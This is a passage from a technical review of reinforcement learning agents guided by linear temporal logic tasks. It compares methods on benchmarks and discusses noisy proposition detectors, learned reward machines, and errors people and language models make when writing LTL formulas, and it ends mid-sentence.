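GenZ-LTL therefore sets a time limit based on the longest time the agent needed for any subgoal at the end of training. If the agent exceeds it, the program marks the subgoal as impossible and picks the next best one. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL have no such mechanism and got stuck in this test.

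The switch is safe as long as the agent has obeyed the avoid conditions during its failed attempt. But it helps only when the agent can't complete a subgoal. In the locked-rooms example, the agent completes "go to blue" and ends up in the wrong room, where no alternative subgoal can help. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on a satisfiable formula because it chooses subgoals greedily. If the agent can restart in the same environment, they suggest trying the possible sequences one by one.

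### How well single subgoals worked

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL on four of Jackermeier and Abate's tasks per environment and on four more complex ones of their own:

| Tasks | Success, DeepLTL | Success, GenZ-LTL | Steps, DeepLTL | Steps, GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier tasks | 0.87 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| LetterWorld, more complex tasks | 0.76 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
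| ZoneEnv, earlier tasks | 0.91 | 0.99 | 220 | 255 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex tasks | 0.87 | 0.98 | 505 | 409 |

DeepLTL's success rate on the earlier LetterWorld tasks was 0.87, well below the 0.99 in its original evaluation. The rate was lower partly because Guo and colleagues always took the policy's most probable action, whereas Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from its probabilities. Sampling raised DeepLTL's success rate but also its violation rate.

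When DeepLTL succeeded on the earlier ZoneEnv tasks, it needed fewer steps, as expected from planning a route with the next goal in mind. This advantage disappeared on the more complex tasks, which were longer than DeepLTL's training sequences.

GenZ-LTL had a larger advantage on infinite tasks, which Guo and colleagues ran for ten times as long as training episodes. On a task of visiting blue and green forever while avoiding the other two colours, it violated the formula in 7% of runs and averaged 55 rounds in the rest. DeepLTL violated the formula in 39% of runs and averaged 30 rounds in the rest. With a four-legged robot in place of the simple one, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 95% of the earlier ZoneEnv tasks and DeepLTL on 9%. Both methods kept the small networks they had used for the simple robot.

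These results compare complete methods, so they don't show how much of the difference came from using single subgoals. GenZ-LTL also used reduced observations and separate training for safety.

### When several propositions are true at once

In LetterWorld and the standard ZoneEnv, at most one proposition is true at a time. Jackermeier and colleagues built a warehouse environment where several can be true at once. A robot can carry a crate, a vase, both or neither, and can be in region A, in region B, at the door or elsewhere, so the five propositions have 16 possible assignments.

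DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each assignment, so its encoding does not represent what {crate, region B} has in common with {crate}. StructLTL, by Jackermeier and colleagues, gives the policy Boolean formulas instead. Suppose four propositions a, b, c and d can be true in any combination, and the automaton advances on {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} or {a, b, d}. A standard minimisation algorithm reduces this list to a ∧ ¬c.

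The encoder follows the structure of the formula. It starts with a learned vector for each proposition and transforms the vector if the proposition is negated. It then adds up the vectors in each "and" clause and passes the total through a small network, and does the same with the clauses joined by "or". Learning to reach a and b separately can therefore help the agent reach a ∧ b.

StructLTL also gives the policy the later steps of the path. An attention mechanism compares the current goal with each later one and adds a weighted mixture of their encodings to the current goal's encoding. A penalty that grows with distance reduces the weight of goals far in the future. If a condition to reach contains "or", StructLTL splits it into separate paths, so the value function, not the policy, chooses between the alternatives.

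To test whether the agent could combine what it had learned, Jackermeier and colleagues trained it on conjunctions of at most two propositions and tested it on conjunctions of three. Success rates on six such tasks ranged from 77% to 97% for StructLTL, 4% to 78% for DeepLTL, and 45% to 77% for GenZ-LTL. However, GenZ-LTL ran without its observation reduction, which doesn't apply in the warehouse.

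The structured encoding also helped with tasks that required keeping several conditions true at once over time. In one, the robot had to pick up a crate and not put it down until it reached region B. StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time, DeepLTL 67%, and GenZ-LTL without reduced observations 6%. On one of the ten finite warehouse tasks, however, StructLTL scored 80%, behind both DeepLTL and this version of GenZ-LTL. StructLTL also needs a list of the assignments that can occur in the environment, because the minimisation uses this list to decide which conditions it can leave out.

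### Is it worth looking ahead?

Guo and colleagues give several reasons to show the policy only the next subgoal. A policy trained on short sequences may fail on longer ones, and training on longer sequences requires many more examples. Knowing about later subgoals also may not help if the agent can't yet see the places it will need to reach. When Guo and colleagues hid half of the environment, GenZ-LTL did better than DeepLTL. But it had also done better with a full view, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

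The argument for lookahead is that some ways of completing a subgoal make a later one impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in ZoneEnv-NM, a version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes all the green zones for the rest of the episode. On three tasks where this mattered, StructLTL succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, DeepLTL 78% to 89%, and GenZ-LTL 49% to 65%. On the other five, GenZ-LTL did about as well as StructLTL and finished in fewer steps.

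GenZ-LTL's agent can't see purple on its way to another zone, because the reduced observations leave out any colour that is neither a goal nor forbidden. Restoring the full observations didn't help much, and success rates were then 50% to 59%. The agent could see purple, but it still had no information that it would need green later.

If the designer knows about the purple zones, the formula itself can include the warning. Instead of F(blue ∧ F green), the designer could write

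¬purple U (blue ∧ (¬purple U green)).

Purple then becomes a condition to avoid at both steps, so an agent that sees one subgoal at a time has all the information it needs. But the designer must find every such trap beforehand and have a proposition for it, whereas an agent that looks ahead can learn about the trap from experience.

### Six methods in the same code

The studies above used different tasks, code and ways of choosing actions. *Jaxolotl* reimplements six methods in a common framework that runs on graphics processors, where ten training runs of DeepLTL take about eight minutes instead of 14 hours. On ZoneEnv, each reimplementation came within 1.1 percentage points of the reference success rate.

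SpecRLBench, by Guo and colleagues, offers a second way to compare these methods. It runs each one in its original code, so differences in training and testing procedures can affect the results. *Jaxolotl* includes a version of SpecRLBench's robot-arm environment, in which a simulated arm moves its gripper to coloured spheres in the air. The developers of GenZ-LTL built SpecRLBench, and developers of the rival methods DeepLTL and StructLTL built *Jaxolotl*. Favouritism is less of a concern because GenZ-LTL came first in *Jaxolotl* on finite tasks in every environment where its observation reduction applies.

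The success rates on finite tasks, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs, were:

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | not applicable |
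| GenZ-LTL, full observations | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |

With full observations, GenZ-LTL still trains on one subgoal at a time and treats safety separately, but it only slightly outperforms StructLTL in LetterWorld, roughly matches it in ZoneEnv, and does far worse with the robot arm. Most of GenZ-LTL's advantage therefore comes from the reduced observations, and single subgoals don't seem to be easier to learn in every environment.

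GCRL-LTL did better than DeepLTL in LetterWorld, the reverse of Jackermeier and Abate's result. The confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of tasks, so a ranking can change with a different set of formulas.

On tasks that require the agent to keep revisiting places forever, GenZ-LTL with reduced observations again did best wherever it applied. In ZoneEnv, it completed 6.5 ± 0.2 rounds, compared with 5.7 ± 0.1 for GCRL-LTL and 3.7 ± 0.3 for StructLTL.

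The ranking changed on tasks that require reaching a place and staying there. In ZoneEnv, StructLTL averaged 573 ± 48 accepting visits, DeepLTL 540 ± 48, SemLTL 533 ± 37 and GenZ-LTL 492 ± 51, which are too close to rank. GCRL-LTL averaged only 30 ± 3. StructLTL, DeepLTL and SemLTL learn when to jump, while GenZ-LTL jumps as soon as it seems safe and GCRL-LTL as soon as its plan requires it. In the warehouse, StructLTL clearly led SemLTL, averaging 810 ± 30 visits to 674 ± 31.

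### Testing lookahead on its own

*Jaxolotl* also simplifies the conveyor-belt environment from the work on SemLTL so that the agent's first choice, between two one-way belts, is almost the only difficulty. Both belts pass the same items in the same order, but the last required item is in only one of the two rooms at the end.

When the task had more than one item, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time, the same rate as an agent that always takes the same belt. GCRL-LTL fails even though its program scores complete paths, because its policy receives only the next item, which doesn't show which belt the plan requires. Scoring complete paths is therefore not enough if the policy doesn't receive the rest of the chosen path. The methods that give the policy the whole task generally kept high success rates with up to 32 items.

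In the original environment, the agent also has to find the belts and explore the room it arrives in, and it earns nothing until it has collected every item. All the methods that look ahead performed much worse as the number of items grew. Some training runs solved the task perfectly, some always chose the same room, and others never learned to earn any reward.

On the finite tasks in ZoneEnv-NM, StructLTL reached 92.7%, DeepLTL 83.6%, GenZ-LTL 70.0%, GCRL-LTL 66.9% and LTL2Action 44.2%. SemLTL reached only 67.5% although its policy receives information about the whole task, so a policy can have this information and still fail to learn how to use it.

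### Adding more propositions

In its last comparison, *Jaxolotl* adds coloured spheres to the robot-arm environment during training but always tests on tasks that use the first eight. Every method except GenZ-LTL with reduced observations got worse as the number of colours grew. Of the others, StructLTL did best up to nine colours and then declined sharply. By 11 colours, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success, so looking at one subgoal at a time didn't prevent the decline.

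*Jaxolotl* attributes this mainly to grounding, or learning which parts of the observation belong to which proposition. Each new colour adds readings to the observation, and the agent must connect them to the right symbol in its instructions. Methods that look ahead also face many more possible sequences. GenZ-LTL avoids the grounding problem because the designer has already connected the sensors to the propositions and the program passes on only "reach" and "avoid".

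Jackermeier and Abate had found a similar decline in a flat world with 8 to 20 coloured regions, where the agent observes only its own position. The regions never move, so the agent has to memorise where each colour is. Results varied more between training runs as the number of colours increased. If an agent didn't learn to reach one colour during training, it failed every task that required that colour.

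## What happens when the agent misjudges which propositions are true?

A trace is only as accurate as the labelling function that produces it, and a robot with a camera may mistake another object for a key. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier work on reward machines and temporal logic in deep reinforcement learning and found that the vast majority assumed perfect labels.

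### How one false detection spreads

Suppose an agent's task is F(key ∧ X F door), where the door is locked and only the key opens it. On the third step, the detector mistakes a shiny bolt for the key. The automaton moves from q0 (key not reached) to q1 (key reached), and no later event can move it back. The agent heads for the door, which it can't open. The detector correctly reports *door*, the automaton accepts, and a program monitoring the detected trace reports success. The true trace contains a door but no key, so it violates the formula. Progression has the same problem, because the false detection reduces the formula to F door.

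If the detector misses the key, the automaton stays in q0, and the agent can wait at the key until the detector registers it. With G ¬nail, both kinds of error are permanent. A false nail detection sends the automaton to the dead state in an episode with no violation, and if the detector misses a nail, the automaton never records the violation.

Small error rates add up. If the detector falsely reports a key with probability 1% at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is

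$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep this chance below 5%, the error rate would have to be about 0.05% per step.

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in a large share of its reports, because most squares don't contain the object. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office of 108 squares with two coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is a machine and when there isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square and the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is a machine is

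$$\frac{0.99\times 2/108}{0.99\times 2/108+0.01\times 106/108}\approx 0.65.$$

With one key on a grid of 1,250 squares, the same calculation gives only about 7%.

### Tracking probabilities instead of one state

Li and colleagues studied these errors with a robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite, so it uses a model that estimates the probability that each square contains gold. Going to the depot without gold ends the episode in failure.

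The simplest method, thresholding, counts a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and then tracks a single automaton state as usual. This worked well when all errors were small, but it failed whenever the probability for one square fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

Another method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every automaton state. If $b_t(u)$ is the current probability of state u, and $P_t(\sigma)$ is the detector's probability that σ is the set of true propositions, the update is

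$$b_{t+1}(u)=\sum_{u'}\ \sum_{\sigma:\,\delta(u',\sigma)=u} b_t(u')\,P_t(\sigma).$$

If the automaton is certainly in q0 and the detector gives *key* a probability of 0.3, the new belief is 0.7 for q0 and 0.3 for q1. The policy receives these numbers, so it can learn to keep looking until the detector gives *key* a higher probability.

But this update treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot digs twice at a square with a 0.3 probability of gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51. After k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.97 after ten. In reality, either every dig at that square yields gold or none does, so the probability should stay at 0.3. In the experiments, robots that used this method dug at the same square repeatedly. Counting only the first dig at each square made the method much more robust. However, the program then has to recognise when the robot has returned to the same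 state, which is rarely possible with camera images.

Two further tasks use images of a grid in which part of the state is hidden:

- **Traffic light.** A car has to cross an intersection to fetch a package and return home. It sees only what is in front of it, so if it reverses through the intersection it can't tell whether the light is red.
- **Kitchen.** A robot has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see this until it enters the kitchen.

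The follow-up paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes what the trained agents did:

| Method | Gold | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Digs at pyrite, then goes to the depot | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | Digs repeatedly at the same squares | Waits for green | Stays outside the kitchen |
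| Belief that allows for linked readings | Digs at several squares | Waits for green | Does the chores |

The light is red less than half the time, so an agent using thresholding always concludes that a reversing car did not run a red light. In the kitchen task, an agent using independent belief updating counts every step outside as another one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it assigns a 98% probability to each chore being done.

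For the gold task, the last method in the table counts only the first dig at a square. For the other tasks, a recurrent network predicts the automaton state from the whole history. Li and colleagues trained this network on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled with the true automaton states, and continued training it alongside the policy in the traffic and kitchen tasks. These agents did about as well as agents with perfect labels, while a recurrent policy that didn't use the automaton made little progress.

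Such a network can also revise an earlier belief. Suppose a robot grabs at something in the dark and has a 50% chance of having found the key. Then the light comes on and its gripper is empty. The probability of q1 should drop to zero, but independent belief updating can't lower it, because the automaton has no edge from q1 back to q0. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that when part of the state is hidden, this update can give wrong beliefs however good the detector is.

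Because the network predicts the states of one particular automaton, a new formula requires a new network and new training data, whereas a detector for single propositions works with any formula that uses them. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, as a detector by asking it the colour of the square the car was on. On recorded traffic episodes, GPT-4o was nearly as useful as a classifier trained for the purpose.

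### Learning the detectors from reward

Training a detector usually requires someone to label images. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) replaces these labels with the rewards the agent receives. If the task is F(key ∧ X F door) and an episode ends with a reward of +1, then some image must have shown the agent at the key and a later one must have shown it at the door. A network guesses the probability $p_t(j)$ of each proposition j at step t, and a differentiable version of the automaton turns these guesses into a belief:

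$$b_t=\sum_j p_t(j)\,b_{t-1}T_j.$$

The vector $b_t$ lists the probability of each automaton state, and the matrix $T_j$ gives the transitions for proposition $j$. The program predicts the reward from $b_t$ and adjusts the detector until the predictions match the actual rewards.

Several detectors may fit the same rewards. For the task F key ∧ F door, a detector that mistakes every key for a door and every door for a key still predicts every reward correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The task F(key ∧ X F door) would expose the error because it requires the key to come before the door.

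Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* by training one detector on 10,000 formulas at once. At each step, they progress the formula using the detector's most likely proposition, and LTL2Action's graph network encodes the result for the policy. They train the graph network only in the single-state practice environment and then freeze it, because this made learning more stable while the detector was still unreliable.

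They compared this agent with an LTL2Action agent that had true labels and with the method of Kuo, Katz and Barbu, which also works without labels. One environment was a Minecraft-like grid seen as an image, and the other was FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circles. The layout changed every episode. The average rewards over five training runs, with +1 for success and −1 for a violation, were:

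| Environment and tasks | Learned detector | True labels | Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, parallel sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Grid, longer parallel sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Grid, one item to avoid throughout | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Grid, longer sequences, one item to avoid | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| FlatWorld, parallel sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| FlatWorld, more parallel sequences | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
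| FlatWorld, one colour to avoid throughout | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

In the grid, the detector became reliable within the first 5% of training. It learned faster on avoidance tasks, where touching the forbidden item brings an immediate −1, than on tasks that give no reward until the agent completes the whole task. In FlatWorld, the agent failed the avoidance tasks even with true labels, so the detector did not cause that failure.

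The detector's accuracy in FlatWorld was a little above 95%. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, the agent would almost certainly receive at least one wrong label in 100 steps, yet it did nearly as well as with true labels. Pannacci and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how hard it is to judge whether the agent is close enough to a zone. An error at the edge of a zone the agent is about to enter probably does much less harm than one far from any zone.

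These agents still depended indirectly on true labels, because the environment used the true labelling function to decide when to give +1 or −1. Something therefore had to judge every episode correctly, though this may take much less work than labelling every image. The method also assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step.

### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues start from noisy sensors and learn the automaton itself. An automaton that explained every recorded trace exactly would have to include the sensors' mistakes. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe the same problem when the noise is in the rewards instead of the labels: ordinary methods find either no consistent machine or one of enormous size. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, therefore tolerates some contradictions:

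1. It converts each sensor reading into a probability, as in the coffee example.
2. For each episode, it samples ten possible traces by drawing each proposition as true or false with that probability.
3. It searches for an automaton that balances small size against the number of sampled traces it gets wrong. Traces that come up more often count for more.
4. It trains a policy on the environment state and the belief over automaton states, and learns a new automaton if the beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the actual outcomes.

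The method assumes that the agent always learns for certain whether an episode has ended in success or failure.

The tests used an office grid and WaterWorld, the environment with moving coloured balls. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required items were noisy, and their detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM generally matched an agent that had a handwritten automaton, although it took longer to train. It did worse only when it had to visit four places in order with 80% accurate sensors, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

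Longer tasks were harder to learn. With sensors that were 80% accurate, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, slightly worse with four, and far worse with five. Episodes without sensor errors become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. The search for an automaton also became slow. On the four-place task with the same sensors, it took 27% of the running time on average and up to 75%.

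Thresholding was sensitive to the chosen threshold here too. When every detection had a probability of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 accepted them all and worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected them all and made learning impossible.

### Can reward draw an agent to the detector's mistakes?

If the detector also determines the reward, the agent can earn reward from the detector's mistakes. Suppose a poster of a key hangs two steps from the start and the detector always mistakes it for the real key, which is 20 steps away. The door is ten steps from either. With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the door by way of the poster earns 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89, while fetching the real key first earns 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so training would favour the poster. The detector might be wrong on only one square in 1,250, but the trained agent would visit that square in every episode, so a low average error rate offers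 little protection.

Li and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their agents received the true reward during training. They do show that errors in tracking the task can by themselves cause behaviour such as digging at the same square repeatedly. True reward can also teach an agent to avoid situations where the detector is uncertain. In another of their tasks, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The detector was least certain at the distance where a touch began to count, and the trained car drove closer than that.

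Prob-IRM computes the training reward from noisy labels. At each step, the agent earns the increase in its belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. Without discounting or shaping, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. The agent is therefore rewarded for believing it has succeeded, and this belief can rise without good reason. In Parac and colleagues' example, an agent that keeps bumping into a wall beside a possible coffee machine becomes more confident that it has coffee, from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. They say the problem had minimal practical impact in their experiments.

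When all the relevant sensors were noisy, the handwritten automaton did worse than the learned one. Small probabilities of having collected the coffee and reached the office accumulated with every step, and the program could end the episode as soon as the estimated probability that the task was over reached 0.5. This probability grew more slowly in the learned automaton.

Parac and colleagues ran the test closest to the poster example, replacing the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The agent observes only its position, so these classifiers probably misread the same squares in the same way every time. Agents fell short of the best performance with both the learned and the handwritten automaton. But this result doesn't distinguish agents that sought out misread squares from agents that were merely misled by them, so it doesn't show whether reward draws agents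 to a detector's mistakes.

### What a learned proposition means

When a designer writes the labelling function, *key* means whatever the designer's test checks for, but when the detector is trained on reward, *key* means any pattern that helps the automaton predict the reward. If the key always lies on a red mat during training, a detector for red mats predicts the reward as well as a detector for keys. The formula F(key ∧ X F door) looks the same with either detector, but the red-mat detector would send the agent to the wrong place in a building with other red mats.

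Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, go further and learn the propositions and the automaton together, without a formula. The designer chooses only the number of symbols and automaton states. In the experiments, the program had the correct number of symbols, five, and either 5 or 30 states. Over five runs per task, the agents generally received more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid, and the number of states made little difference. Dewidar and Umili argue that an automaton is easier to explain than a recurrent network. But the learned automaton's edges have labels such as "symbol 3", so someone has to work out which observations trigger each symbol before anyone can interpret the automaton.

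Behaviour alone can't determine what the symbols mean either. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the labels and the automaton by watching an agent that already knows the task. If the agent in the corridor goes left from the middle after one history and right after another, the two histories must have led to different automaton states. Shehab and colleagues prove that the histories have to be as long as the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of automaton states, which is 144 steps for 16 squares and three automaton states. Even then, the method recovers the labels only up to "policy equivalence", meaning that the result explains the same behaviour in the same environment but may assign different propositions to the squares than the designer did.

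Krug and Neider's conditions on the raw state avoid this ambiguity because anyone can read a bound on a coordinate, but such conditions are hard to write for a key in a camera image.

A learned automaton can also leave out part of the task. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful trace therefore includes coffee, so the smallest automaton that fits the data checks only for the office. In a building with a second entrance, it would accept an agent that arrived without coffee.

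## Do people and translation systems write the formula they mean?

Even with accurate detectors, an agent given the wrong formula pursues what the formula means, not what its author intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The roboticist giving the talk began with a short introduction to LTL, which contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

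### The mistakes people make

Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of tests between 2020 and 2022. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them, which revealed where people disagreed. The team turned the most revealing questions into a survey for 57 students in the next year's course, and gave a shorter version to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. From the second round on, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a formula was true of a given trace. The shares of wrong translations were:

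| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. It occurred in 47 of the 285 formulas from the second round and in 7 of the 58 from researchers. One question asked for a formula meaning that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later. The answer is G(red → F blue), but red → F blue looks plausible too. Take the trace

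∅, {red}, ∅, ∅, …

in which the red light comes on once and the blue light never does. The formula without G is true, because it constrains only position 0, where the red light is off and the implication requires nothing. The formula with G is false, because no blue light follows the red one at position 1.

Another mistake concerns F. The question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers treated F as if it picked out the first red state, which leads to answers such as

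F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

But any state in the trace can satisfy F. In the trace {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅, ∅, …, the light comes on twice. The formula is still true because the light is on at position 2 and never again. A correct answer is F red ∧ G(red → X G ¬red), which is false on this trace because the light comes on again after position 0. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption about F in a published robotics paper.

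When reading formulas, many people thought that *red U blue* allows the red light to stay on forever without the blue light ever coming on. Half of the students in the second round and nine of the 11 in the last made this mistake. A designer who reads U this way might write *¬door U key* to keep the agent away from the door until it has the key, without realising that the formula also requires the agent to get the key.

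Greenman and colleagues make a slip of this kind themselves when they call G(red) U (¬red), which some participants wrote, unsatisfiable. Under their definition of U, the right-hand side can be true immediately, so the formula is true of every trace in which the red light is off in the first state.

Some errors came from the notation. The second-round students used Electrum, a language that writes X as "after", and some of them wrote "after" between two events, as in English. Electrum accepted these formulas because it inserted an "and" between neighbouring terms. The board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed that the tool should insert the "and" only at line breaks, and the next year's course renamed the operator "next_state".

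All the students came from one course at one university, and none had a tool to show them example traces. People seemed better at judging traces than at writing formulas. In the second round, Greenman and colleagues linked 64 of 513 judgements, about 12%, to a misconception.

### From a sentence to a formula

If people find LTL hard to write, a program could translate their English into it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides this translation into steps. One of its examples is a clumsy instruction that a warehouse robot must, at every moment, drop off the long chair at the loading dock, wait, or look for the glass for alcoholic drinks.

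1. **Lifting** finds the phrases that stand for propositions and replaces them with placeholders. The instruction becomes "at every moment, at least one of p₁, p₂ or p₃ holds".
2. **Translation** turns the lifted sentence into a formula, G(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ p₃).
3. **Grounding** matches each placeholder to a name in the robot's vocabulary: *deliver(bench, loading dock)*, *idle* and *search(wine glass)*. The program has to work out that the long chair is a bench.

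Grounding only chooses the right name. Whether the robot can detect a wine glass is a separate problem for the labelling function.

VLTL-Bench covers a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. It builds its sentences from 43 templates, each a sentence pattern paired with a formula. NL2TL, which uses a small language model trained for translation, turned every correctly lifted sentence into the right formula. Grounding was much harder. For each domain, the best of three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1-mini, got all the propositions right in 69% of sentences for search and rescue, 51% for traffic lights and 13% for the warehouse.

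NL2TL scored 54%, 60% and 46% on the complete task with the best available component at every step. The warehouse figure is probably too high, since it is far above the 13% for grounding. The three scores are also almost identical to those from a weaker test, which checks only whether the formula accepts one good trace and rejects one bad trace. A formula with a wrong proposition can sometimes pass that test.

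### What counts as a correct translation?

The simplest way to score a translation is to compare its text with a reference formula. If the reference is *G ¬nail*, this method marks *¬F nail* wrong even though the two formulas mean the same. Giving partial credit for matching symbols can reward a formula with the wrong meaning. *F(key ∧ F door)* and *F key ∧ F door* contain the same symbols in the same order and differ only in their brackets, but the second allows the agent to visit the door first.

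Logical equivalence is a better test. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies one but not the other, which means that

$$(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)\vee(\neg\varphi\wedge\psi)$$

is unsatisfiable. Programs such as Spot can check this by translating the formulas into automata.

This test still depends on the reference formula being correct. One VLTL-Bench sentence has the form "if p₁ holds and p₂ holds next, then p₃ holds in the step after that". Its reference formula begins with G, although the sentence contains no "always" or "whenever". The later benchmark in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) gives its models an example that translates a similar "if" without an outer G, so a program that follows one convention will lose marks under the other.

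### Unfamiliar and complicated formulas

A language model writes its output one token, or piece of text, at a time, and some of its formulas may not be grammatical. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, prevent this by allowing only tokens that can come next in a formula. After G, for example, a proposition or an opening bracket can follow, but ∧ can't. If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$, the probability of an allowed token is

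$$p'(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u\in V_t}\exp(z_u)},$$

and every other token has probability 0. This leaves at most 20 choices per step, compared with the 32,182 in the vocabulary of NL2TL's translation model. Training uses the same restriction, so the model doesn't waste effort on learning to avoid impossible tokens. A separate model handles lifting by giving each word the number of the proposition it belongs to, or 0. It can therefore give "it" the same number as the object that "it" refers to.

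With 2,000 training examples, this method, GraFT, translated more than 99% of test sentences correctly on each of three older datasets. When trained on only two of the datasets, it scored 63%, 41% or 21% on the third, depending on which one was left out. NL2TL scored 60%, 23% and 15%. The grammar guarantees that a formula is well formed, but the formula can still be wrong, since *F key* and *G key* are both well formed. The near-perfect scores also reflect the datasets' lack of variety. One has only 39 distinct formulas after lifting, and none has more than 188.

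Bayat and colleagues built their benchmark to have more variety. They generated random formulas, discarded trivial and impossible ones, and kept 897 with different meanings. For 578 of these they added a rewritten version with the same meaning. A program turned each formula into stilted English by fixed rules, and three language models then paraphrased the result, giving 5,900 sentences in total. The shares of translations equivalent to the reference were:

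| Model | No examples in the prompt | A few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 59% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 47% |

Translations were less often correct when the formula was larger, its temporal operators were more deeply nested, or its automaton was larger. The formula F(key ∧ X F door) has six symbols and a nesting depth of three, while the benchmark includes formulas with up to 80 symbols and a depth of up to nine. Bayat and colleagues estimated the effect of each measure with the others held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a correct translation by about 0.44 for automaton size, 0.65 for formula size, and 0.77 for nesting depth. Sentence length had a much smaller effect.

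Some of the apparent translation errors came from mistakes in the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and eventually rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised average success by about ten percentage points. Because the formulas are random, the success rates don't estimate how often a model would mistranslate an everyday instruction.

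In a separate test, the sentences described where a robot should go among coloured regions, so the model also had to match the wording to the robot's propositions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the sentences correctly 48% of the time. Translation was less reliable than planning. When a translation was correct and the planning software supported the formula, the software found a controller in 97% of cases, and every controller it found satisfied the formula.

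### Multiple-choice translation

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace text generation with a fixed list of questions. For the instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2, the questions are whether there is a place to visit, which place it is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place that is. A classifier with about 421 million parameters reads the instruction once and answers all the questions. A simple program then assembles the answers into

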